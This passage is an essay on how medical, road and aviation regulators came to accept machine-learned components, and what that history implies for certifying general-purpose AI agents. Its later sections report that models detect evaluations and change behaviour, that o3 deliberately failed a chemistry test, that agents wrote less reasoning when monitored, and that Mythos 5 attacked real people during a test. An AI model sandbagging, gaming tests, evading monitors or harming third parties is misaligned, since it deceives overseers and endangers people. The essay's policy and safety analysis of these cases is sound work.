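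Trade unions objected to the change. Workers are the most likely to be hurt by these machines and usually have no say in which ones their employer buys. If the Commission uses all the time it has, manufacturers could sell machines under the new regulation for about a year and a half before the transferred safeguards are in place.

How much protection workers lose in the meantime depends on how far the machinery rules already cover the same ground.

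| Subject | AI Act's high-risk requirements | Machinery Regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Relevant and sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible | For machines controlled by sensor data, a description of the data where appropriate |
| Human control | People can oversee the system and intervene | People can correct a self-evolving machine at all times |
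| Records | The system automatically logs events | The machine records safety-related decisions, and the data remain available for a year |
| Risk assessment | Continues throughout the system's life | Includes foreseeable hazards from the machine's self-evolving behaviour |

The argument about duplication is convincing for records and human control, where the two laws have similar requirements, but much weaker for training data. The Machinery Regulation can require a manufacturer to describe its data but sets no explicit standard for their quality, even though much of what a learned component is supposed to do is defined only in those data. A notified body could still ask whether the warehouse images include enough crouching people in dim light, because the regulation requires the safety function to work. Until the Commission transfers the safeguards, the notified body will largely decide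 for itself how hard to press the manufacturer on this.

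## Why the positions changed

The FDA approved a neural network in 1995, and Germany approved the first Level 3 car under UN rules in 2021. By 2025 the FAA had agreed on a way to certify one small network. Industrial committees are still writing their requirements. A good explanation must account for both this order and the burst of activity in several sectors from about 2018. Six explanations are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

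| Explanation | When acceptance should come | Which sector should move first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better technical evidence | Once researchers have methods that work | The one whose networks are easiest to verify |
| Functions nobody could specify by hand | Once networks are good at them | The ones that rely most on images |
| Accidents | Soon after a serious one | Cars |
| Products already in use | After sales have begun | American cars, which need no prior approval |
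| Pressure from companies | After companies apply or join committees | The one where companies have most to gain |
| Laws with deadlines | Shortly before the deadline | European machinery and aviation |

### Why so much happened after 2018

Progress in image recognition best explains the timing. Neural networks became much better at it from 2012, when a network called AlexNet won a major contest by a wide margin. By the end of 2019, the FDA had authorised IDx-DR, ISO had published its first document on harm that occurs without a malfunction, and EUROCAE had formed its AI committee. These bodies set rules or standards for very different products, so they were probably responding to the same change in technology.

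Aviation engineers give this reason too. On an industry panel that Evans reported on, Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace said that machine learning makes possible "new types of tasks we couldn't model analytically". Jean-Guillaume Durand said that only three functions in Joby's autonomous flight system use it: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. *Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics* (2024) likewise argues that older technology can already provide most of what autonomous flight needs, which leaves neural networks for the rest.

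The need for vision created much of the demand for machine-learned components, but the aviation project that got furthest was Collins's cruise-altitude network, which replaced an algorithm that already worked. Collins and the FAA started with something easier to check than a vision system.

Better technical evidence does not explain well why the positions changed when they did. EASA published its objectives for learning assurance in 2021, then commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to find what it called "efficient and practicable means of compliance" with them. The agency had decided what companies should show before it knew how they could show all of it. The FAA was in a similar position in 2024, when it estimated that shared methods for highly critical frozen models might take another three to five years.

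The guidelines that Aston University and Lloyd's Register tried out in the 1990s are further evidence against this explanation. They included several checks that reappear in EASA's guidance, but IEC and RTCA added nothing like them when they revised their software standards in 2010 and 2011. Assessors had a reasonable method for small networks, but few companies wanted to put such a network in a critical product.

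Laws with deadlines came too late to start the change. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 14 months after EASA published its roadmap, and neither the FDA nor the FAA faced a comparable deadline. The Act later led EASA to write formal rules, but the EU can postpone its requirements, as it did for machinery.

The fact that products were already in use explains why positions changed on cars, but it explains little else. Makers of medical devices needed approval before they could sell, yet medicine was the first field to change its position. Even for cars, the first international rules for approving automated driving came from the UN system, which requires approval before sale.

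### Why medicine came first

The FDA's first approval came more than 20 years before aviation's first guidance. The kind of evidence each regulator already accepted, such as the FDA's clinical trials, explains this gap better than any of the six explanations, none of which accounts for it well.

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied a related disagreement about conventional computers. In *Proof and the computer* (1996), he distinguishes two ideas of what it means to prove that a system meets its specification. A formal proof follows fixed rules at every step, so a machine can check it. A rigorous argument is closer to what mathematicians normally publish, and convinces experts without spelling out every step. He traces formal proof to the authority of logic and rigorous argument to that of mathematics.

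In the 1980s, British defence researchers designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses, and its promoters said they had proved its design correct. Critics replied that the formal proof covered only some of the steps between the specification and the circuit. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which was licensed to sell VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence, partly over the claim of proof. The company went out of business before the court could rule on what "proof" meant.

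Professions disagree about what counts as evidence that a learned component is safe. To a medical statistician, a well-run trial is strong evidence even if nobody can explain the network. An aviation software engineer expects to trace each behaviour to a requirement, and may regard the same trial as only a first step. This would explain why medicine accepted learned components first, even though its networks were no easier to understand than those in other fields.

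Professional habits are not the whole explanation, because a trial could measure the error rates that mattered in medicine but not those that aviation allows for critical systems. But these habits probably contribute to the dispute between the FAA and the committee writing ED-324/ARP6983 over how much the development process should count.

MacKenzie also warned that companies and regulators tempt people who verify computer systems to claim certainty, and that verifiers should resist. The same temptation exists for neural networks, since a customer told that one is "proved safe" may not ask which rules the proof covered.

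### What accidents changed

Crashes had more effect on what evidence authorities asked for than on when they accepted machine-learned components. After the fatal crashes in Florida and Tempe, and the crash in which a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian, regulators and standards committees paid more attention to driver supervision, foreseeable misuse and reporting after sale. Some of this work was already under way, since ISO had started its work on harm that occurs without a malfunction before the Tempe crash.

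Accidents delayed particular companies much more than the technology. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, for example, while Waymo kept operating.

The other sectors changed their positions without a comparable accident. No disaster led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR, and no airliner had crashed because of a learned component. Medicine's most instructive failure, the mammography aids that brought no clear benefit, did not resemble an accident.

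### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's most influential crashes of the period involved conventional software. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX less than three months old crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*).

Boeing had given the aircraft a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. AirInsight's *The Future and the FAA* adds that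 MCAS could move the horizontal tail four times as far as Boeing had first planned.

MCAS broadly did what its requirements described, but the requirements were dangerous because Boeing had underestimated the effects of a false reading and expected too much of the pilots. Traceability and structural coverage do not catch this kind of mistake, since both compare the software with requirements that engineers have already accepted.

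The FAA had also left much of the certification work to Boeing. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's own employees can make findings on the agency's behalf. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* treats this delegation as a key part of the aircraft's certification. Congress had wanted the FAA to delegate more, and less than a month before the first crash, a new law required the agency to speed up certification, partly by making full use of its powers to delegate.

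The MAX stayed out of service for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The act required extensive changes to the delegation scheme and the FAA's oversight of it, and made it illegal to put undue pressure on the employees who do the delegated work. It also required manufacturers to have a formal system for managing safety risks, and the FAA to review its guidance on how pilots interact with aircraft systems. Congress also repealed two of the provisions on faster certification that it had passed in 2018.

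The reform kept delegation but put it under closer supervision. Steve Dickson, then head of the FAA, told Congress that the agency had "reset the relationship with Boeing" (Johnson, 2021). In 2023 the FAA moved to require manufacturers to disclose detailed safety-critical information about flight controls, according to American Machinist's *FAA Implementing New Jet Certification Standards* (2023).

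Congress later relaxed the Act's deadline for modern crew-alerting systems, which would have blocked two new versions of the MAX. It let the FAA certify them without those systems, but in return Boeing had to fit other safety improvements to the whole fleet (AVweb, *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications*).

#### Did the crashes affect attitudes to AI?

There is no good evidence that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes delayed work on certifying machine learning. EUROCAE announced its AI committee three months after the second crash, and EASA published its roadmap while the MAX was still grounded. The FAA began formal work with companies on machine learning later, in about 2022, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The MAX may have kept the FAA's certification staff busy until then, but nobody involved appears to have given that as the reason.

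The FAA's 2024 roadmap mentions neither the crashes nor the 2020 Act. AirInsight argues that regulators already struggle to evaluate software such as MCAS and will find AI even harder, but no regulator appears to have made the same argument publicly.

The crashes may still have had an indirect effect. In the roadmap, the FAA said it planned to ask applicants to disclose early any use of AI and to be directly involved in their projects. That fits the mood in Washington after 2020, although the agency's stated reason is that the technology is new.

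The FAA also wants to treat most problems between pilots and AI as ordinary human-factors problems. Congress ordered closer attention to pilots' reactions because of the MAX, and that requirement should therefore apply to learned components too, without any rule that mentions AI.

### How regulators trust what they cannot test

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, explains aviation's slowness without relying on any particular crash. Tests and calculations cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that regulators require, yet decades of service suggest that airliners achieve them. Downer argues that this is because manufacturers change their designs very slowly, so experience with old aircraft is good evidence about new ones, and because they investigate failures thoroughly and correct what they find.

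Engineers learned from two crashes in the 1950s that the De Havilland Comet's square windows caused cracks at the corners, which pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows since. Manufacturers later waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and new composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, even though both were expected to save fuel.

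Downer's example of an aircraft that broke the pattern is Concorde, which had a radically different design and one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. Downer takes this as evidence that it was roughly ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. But one crash is weak evidence, and Concorde may have been unlucky. Based on the Congressional Research Service's worldwide figures, an airliner making 50,000 flights would have had about a 19% chance of at least one fatal crash at the 1977 accident rate, and about 2% at the 2017 rate.

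The broader argument fits the treatment of learned components well. They differ sharply from earlier avionics and have almost no service record, so an industry that relies on experience can be expected to admit them late and start with uses where failure matters least. The FAA and EASA have both done this.

#### Judging the engineers

*Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) argues that the FAA copes with aircraft it cannot fully assess by assessing the people who build them. FAA officials could not master every system, but they could learn which engineers were careful and respected by their colleagues. In 1980 the FAA's two main certification branches had about three designees for every member of their own staff, and by 1992 they had 11. Government auditors concluded in 1993 that designees were doing 90 to 95% of the regulatory work.

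Process evidence has a similar purpose. Downer quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who wrote that because assessors cannot measure "how well we've done", they look at "how hard we tried".

Judging the engineers is harder when regulators do not know the field. The FAA conceded in its roadmap that it could not rely on its usual aviation experience for AI, and described hiring a chief adviser and several specialists. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the FAA as a case study and identified too little in-house expertise and a lack of standards for testing AI as obstacles. Wes Ryan, who spent 20 years at the FAA, told the panel in Evans that the agency "wants the industry to help teach the regulator".

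This helps explain EASA's joint projects with Daedalean, which let EASA officials judge whether Daedalean's engineers were competent. The drawback was that Daedalean gained influence over the rules.

The usual defence of this arrangement is that crashes are bad for business, so manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as regulators do. Downer found the argument credible but incomplete, because manufacturers also face heavy commercial pressure to get a new aircraft certified. The MAX crashes supported that doubt. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* counts them among several signs that Boeing's engineering culture had declined. A company's past record is a poor guide to its next product if the people and priorities that produced it have changed.

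### Accepting learning, or narrowing it

Aviation regulators and companies have made learned components acceptable mostly by not letting them learn in service. Ford described the result to the panel as "deterministic AI". The FAA similarly describes a trained model as "just a mathematical function" and its implementation as "entirely traditional".

Freezing a model preserves much of what assessors are used to, including repeatable tests and a fixed version to approve. A frozen network that misreads an image of a snow-covered runway, for example, will misread that image every time. But freezing does not make a model's behaviour easy to predict. According to a 2002 review of MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* in *American Scientist*, computers are made of perfectly logical parts yet are the most unpredictable machines in daily life.

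Still, the committees made an important concession when they accepted other evidence in place of detailed written requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's AI programme manager, who calls this a change "towards an assurance on the learning" and considers it the main difficulty. Developers have to justify a certified network very differently from ordinary software, even though the two may behave alike in service.

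Continued learning is still mostly excluded, though Durand hopes aviation can find something between fixed and self-learning systems, much like the FDA's change plans.

### Evidence or pressure

Regulators' refusals are the main reason to think acceptance followed evidence rather than pressure. Companies have wanted to certify vision networks for aircraft since at least 2018, and none appears to have succeeded. If pressure had been enough, Daedalean would probably have been selling a certified traffic detector years ago. Manufacturers are heavily represented on the committee writing aviation's standard, but they have not finished it or extended it to Levels A and B. The FDA authorised IDx-DR only after a trial with locked software and targets agreed in advance.

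The argument that pressure changed the positions rests mainly on timing. Thales approached EASA before the agency had a method for assessing AI, and the FAA wrote its roadmap after an advisory committee asked it to reduce uncertainty for industry. Start-ups also tried to shape the methods. Reim's *Xwing, Daedalean To Harmonize Certification Approaches To AI* reports that the two companies agreed to share data and align their approaches to certification.

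According to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021), EASA's draft guidance of April 2021 drew on its second study with Daedalean, which came out in May. For the first weeks of the consultation, people commenting on the draft could not read one of the studies behind it.

Outside aviation, some companies won approval on evidence that was limited or secret. The FDA cleared most AI devices because they resembled older products, and the safety file for Tesla's European approvals is confidential.

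Regulators' own statements do not establish why their positions changed. In the foreword to one of its AI documents, EASA writes that AI could improve safety in ways that were "previously unimaginable", while the FAA emphasises industry's need for clarity. Neither cites a test result that changed its position. But agencies write such documents partly to encourage applicants, and few would admit to giving in to pressure.

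The most useful cases are those where there was either adequate evidence or strong commercial demand, but not both. In the 1990s, researchers had a workable way to assess small networks, but there was little commercial demand for them and the standards did not change. Since 2018, companies have pushed hard to use vision networks in aircraft without strong enough evidence, and aviation authorities have written guidance but not approved the products. Demand therefore seems to explain why regulators started work, while in aviation the available evidence has limited how far they went.

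Medical and road regulators have sometimes accepted more than aviation regulators on weaker evidence, especially when a doctor or driver remained responsible. Aviation regulators could also become less cautious. If EASA opened Level B to vision networks before anyone had found a convincing way to assure them, that would be good evidence that its limits had also started to depend on pressure.

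## What the history implies for certifying general-purpose AI

As of December 2026, no safety authority appears to have certified a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, for any use its users choose. Authorities have accepted learned components under some combination of seven conditions, but few approvals met all seven. For example, road authorities asked little about training data, and no doctor checks IDx-DR's results.

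The conditions are hardest to meet for an agent, a language model that carries out a task by itself using tools such as email or a web browser. Suppose an airline gives an agent access to its email, defect reports and ordering system, and tells it to make sure no aircraft has to wait for a part.

| Condition | The agent as described | After narrowing the use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed purpose | Fails, because the same agent could negotiate contracts or write software | Restored if it can only order parts |
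| Stated operational design domain | Fails, because anyone can email it anything | Partly restored if it accepts only a standard form |
| Frozen model | Fails if the supplier updates the model or the agent keeps a memory | Restored if the airline can fix the version and clear the memory |
| Known training data | Fails | No present substitute |
| Tests that resemble use | Doubtful, because the model may recognise a test | Still doubtful, with only partial remedies |
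| Limited criticality | Fails, because a wrong part could end up on an aircraft | Restored if inspectors check every part before anyone fits it |
| A human or monitor able to intervene | Weak, because its work is varied and fast | Restored where a simple program can check each action |

Narrowing an AI system's operational design domain can make its inputs easier to cover, but it can also remove much of the need for AI. Engineers could divide the conditions for EASA's landing aid into 2,700 boxes and count the images in each. A 20-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible versions. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to sort into boxes. Replacing the email with a form that has fields for the part number, aircraft and quantity solves this problem, but an ordinary program could then do much of the agent's job.

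An agent's actions also affect the conditions it later faces. If it emails a supplier to ask for a discount, it gets a different reply than if it had asked for faster delivery. Testers can't use recorded emails to see how it would handle conversations that never took place.

The gap in evidence about training data is harder to close. A reviewer can ask whether a camera network's images include enough rain, but developers train language models on vast amounts of text that nobody collected with aircraft parts in mind, and the airline usually cannot see it. Full access would not help much, because nobody can say which documents a model must be trained on to order parts correctly. Medical and road regulators managed without detailed evidence about training data because they could rely on performance tests, but those tests are also weaker for an agent.

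Criticality is easier to control. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that an agent can do more harm when it has more access and when the stakes are higher. The airline can therefore reduce the risk by taking access away.

It can also add a conventional monitor, such as a short program that blocks any part not approved for the aircraft. But no short program can check open-ended work. Developers typically have one advanced model monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Such a monitor is neither simple nor conventionally assured. It may also make the same errors as the agent. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that their errors were substantially correlated, even between large models from different companies.

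Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Human approval is also an incomplete safeguard. Tan cites evidence that both experts and beginners rely too heavily on automated advice, and that training alone does not prevent this.

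### Models that suspect a test

The altitude-callout network receives only ten height readings, so it cannot distinguish a test flight from a real one. A language model processes written instructions and may detect signs of a test, such as a company name that looks invented or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat. If it then behaves differently, its test results are poor evidence of what it will do in use.

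In 96% of runs in one of the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). According to the same report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts, and OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which leaves the monitor less to check.

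The 3/n rule shows how much this could weaken the evidence. If the airline's agent handled 3,000 independent test orders without a dangerous mistake, the rule would normally put its error rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But suppose the model identified 96% of the orders as possible tests and behaved more cautiously as a result. Only the other 120 orders would then be evidence of its normal behavior, and they would support an upper limit of 1 in 40 on its error rate. This is a worst case, because a model can identify a possible test without changing its behavior.

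How often suspicion changes behaviour is less clear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside its models and judged whether that awareness had influenced a concrete choice. Anthropic judged that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

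An experiment on older OpenAI models gives some idea of the size of the effect. When researchers edited the models' written reasoning to remove the suspicion that they were being tested, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added this suspicion to other reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Tests of ability have the same problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that developers would delete high-scoring models. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately submitted a failing set.

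A model's suspicion that its situation is not real can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think nothing is real.

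Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the improvement. A certifier would need to know which explanation is right, because only better training would make the models safer in use.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, so European regulators now also require tests on the road. The equivalent for an AI agent is a test that it cannot tell from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. This is encouraging, but evaluators would have to repeat the check for every new model, because a more capable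 one may notice clues that earlier models missed. A language model's tendency to behave differently in tests is also harder to find than Volkswagen's code was, because it is spread across the model's weights.

### Certifying each application

One option is to certify the parts-ordering agent rather than the model inside it. The airline would analyse the hazards of that one job, limit the agent's access and show that the surrounding software blocks dangerous actions. This is close to existing practice. The maker of the UpDoc insulin app, for example, left the dose calculation to a fixed algorithm.

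Tan divides the work more finely. For each unit, engineers record whether AI takes part, what checks its output must pass before use, and what happens if the output fails. In a demonstration, Tan split the structural analysis of part of a wing spar into 17 units. Generative AI wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and this output passed its 23 fixed checks at the first attempt. Conventional tools then calculated the stresses. Some of the results looked safe but went to an engineer instead of passing automatically, because there was too little evidence that they would stay the same in a more detailed calculation.

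A major advantage of fixed checks for agents is that they don't depend on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. A program that blocks unapproved parts works equally well whether or not the model treats an order as a test. But it enforces only the rules that engineers thought to write. If they forgot that some seals have a shelf life, the agent could order expired ones and pass every check. Tan likewise distinguishes whether a checker applies its rules correctly from whether those rules capture what people need.

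The main objection is that people buy general-purpose models for tasks that nobody listed in advance. An airline might certify one agent for ordering parts while its staff use the same model for many other jobs. Authorities could require certification only for dangerous uses, as they do for ordinary software, but someone would have to recognise that a use is dangerous before asking for approval.

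Some risks also arise outside any product. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models, which act on aims their developer did not intend, are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through Anthropic's own internal use. A regulator that certified only applications would not examine what a developer does with a model before selling it.

### A safety case for the model

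Developers could instead present a safety case for the model itself, covering internal use as well as sales. An early attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic's August 2026 report is more elaborate, with an argument about misalignment that rests on eight claims. The table simplifies some of them.

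| Claim | What could undermine it |
| --- | --- |
| The models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities | A model that deliberately does badly in tests |
| Known misalignment is likely to do little harm | Giving the model more access than it had when the faults came to light |
| Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely | A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test |
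| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other misalignment | Monitors that miss an agent's actions |
| The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | A threat that nobody imagined |

This is the same kind of argument that Kurd and Kelly sketched for neural networks in 2003, and an assessor can challenge each step. Anthropic supports the third claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Four kinds of evidence are much stronger than one if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that hides its tendencies when it suspects a test would weaken at least two of the four, the tests and the experience with earlier models. One limitation Anthropic lists is that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

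The main objection to this route is that the evidence cannot yet support the conclusion. The developer also chooses and interprets most of that evidence. Outside review is meant to correct for this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has done most of the outside review for Anthropic.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Certifiers cannot keep relying on limited capability as models improve, and a finding of low risk gives them little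 reassurance if the method might miss a high one.

METR has reached similar conclusions about a different risk, that AI could automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR accepted that the risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

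#### How independent the reviews are

METR worked under conditions that would be unusual for an aviation authority. Its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1's research abilities (METR, 2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

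Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Access has since improved. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

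Readers outside the company may still see little of the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, and publishing such information could speed up a dangerous race. But the public then has to trust METR, much as European drivers have to trust the Dutch authority that holds Tesla's safety file.

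The Dutch authority could refuse approval, whereas METR can only publish its opinion. METR also needs companies to agree to take part, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did for the pilot assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to present such a case. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public or society. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply.

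Providers that sign the safety part of the Code write a framework for managing these risks. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The office does not have to approve the model first. Providers decide for themselves which levels of risk are acceptable, so a signatory could follow the Code and still accept more risk than its competitors.

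Some of the Code concerns the provider's organisation more than its model. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, analyses the commitment on who is responsible for risk inside a company. A provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and giving assurance that the management works. It must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

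The analysis draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. The commitment resembles the way the FAA judges aircraft engineers when it cannot check all their work. It provides evidence about process but does not show how a model behaves. Such evidence would have been useful at Uber, where nobody regularly reviewed videos of the test drivers.

### Statistical risk thresholds

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to define acceptable risk as a number. They argue that no major AI law or framework defines it in measurable terms, and that ordinary benchmarks are too fragile to use instead. They cite research in which small changes to the wording or format of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying in 5 to 20% of cases.

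Under the two-stage proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of input variations the system must handle. The developer then uses a sampling method called RoMA to estimate the failure rate across those variations. RoMA doesn't require access to the model's weights, so an outside assessor could repeat the test.

Suppose a car's camera network correctly recognises a pedestrian in a photograph. RoMA adds random noise to the photograph many times and each time records the network's highest score for a wrong answer, such as "lamp post". If those scores follow a bell curve, the method calculates how often they would be high enough to cause a mistake. With an average score of 10%, a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and a failure threshold of 50%, the threshold is five standard deviations above the average, and the estimated chance of failure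 is about 1 in 3.5 million. A thousand samples might be enough to produce this estimate, even if none came close to failing. Its accuracy depends on the bell curve holding far beyond the observed scores.

An extended version, gRoMA, averages the results over many photographs. It starts only from photographs the network classifies correctly, so the developer must separately measure how often the network misclassifies ordinary ones. On the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method.

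A regulator could also divide the permitted risk among different conditions:

total risk ≈ Σ (share of time in each condition × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose the limit is one failure per million hours. If glare is present 10% of the time and four failures are allowed per million hours of glare, glare uses 0.4 of the limit. If the lens is scratched 1% of the time and 20 failures are allowed per million hours with a scratched lens, scratches use another 0.2. That leaves 0.4 for sensor noise, which is always present.

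A strength of the proposal is that the public could see and dispute the accepted risk before a product went on sale. Assessors could also rerun the sampling after each update, which suits models that change often.

The numbers become unrealistic at aviation's strictest level. For automatic braking, Levy and Perl suggest a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. Even if the limit applied to each image instead of each hour, a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence would need

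n = ln(2/0.01) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images

At a million images a second, the test would take about 84,000 years. A test that counts images without a failure would need far fewer, about 4.6 billion, but the images would have to be independent. The method is more practical for modest targets such as 1 in 1,000.

A more basic objection is that RoMA's formal guarantee may not apply to language models, because it requires scores that follow a bell curve. When researchers tested RoMA on text with random typing errors, its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but the scores often did not follow that curve. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or changing the range of variations until the scores do, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of introducing typing errors. A certificate could then leave out the mistakes that real users make.

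The method also assumes that a failure can be defined as a wrong category. The airline's agent might take 40 reasonable steps and still order the wrong part, and no single score measures how close it came. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the certified range, but an agent that reads email will encounter both. The calculation also assumes that the test is a fair sample of normal behaviour, but a model that recognises tests may behave differently during them.

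### Whether aviation is a good precedent

Levy and Perl take aviation as their model. They write that investigators have attributed no commercial crash to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178, and they cite the industry's limit of 10⁻⁹ as evidence that very complex systems can have measurable safety targets.

The record is impressive, but both points support less than they seem to. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes need not count as software failures under that definition, because the software broadly met its requirements. Authorities never measured software against the 10⁻⁹ limit, so the slow design changes and long experience that Downer describes probably explain much of the record.

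The strongest part of the precedent is therefore its gradual approach. Aviation authorities first allowed learned components where failure mattered least. A regulator could do the same with agents by letting them draft orders, then place cheap ones, and watching what went wrong before giving them more access. Mistakes would be smaller and easier to reverse. But this approach has had little testing on learned components. None is known to have caused an airliner crash, mainly because so few have flown.

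The main objection to the precedent is that certification is slow. Daedalean has been seeking certification of its traffic detector for about five years, during which a developer that released a new model every three months would release about 20. Even light reviews have trouble keeping up with new models. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models seven weeks after its assessment of Mythos 5.1, and Cheema was already analysing Mythos 5.2 by 12 November.

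Slow approval could also keep a worse model in use. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident. If an authority had certified Mythos 5 and then taken three years to approve each replacement, customers would have been left with that model. The FDA's change plans offer a compromise, but they are least reliable for a model that may recognise the agreed test.

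Supporters of the precedent can answer that developers choose to replace models rapidly, and that doing so discards the kind of operating experience that makes airliners trustworthy. This is persuasive for an agent used in aircraft maintenance, where an airline loses little by keeping the same model behind fixed checks for several years. It is less practical for the general-purpose model itself, because millions of people already use such models and developers use new ones internally before any outside authority has examined them. Aviation has no precedent for such use, since an airline cannot carry passengers in an aircraft that the authority has not yet certified.
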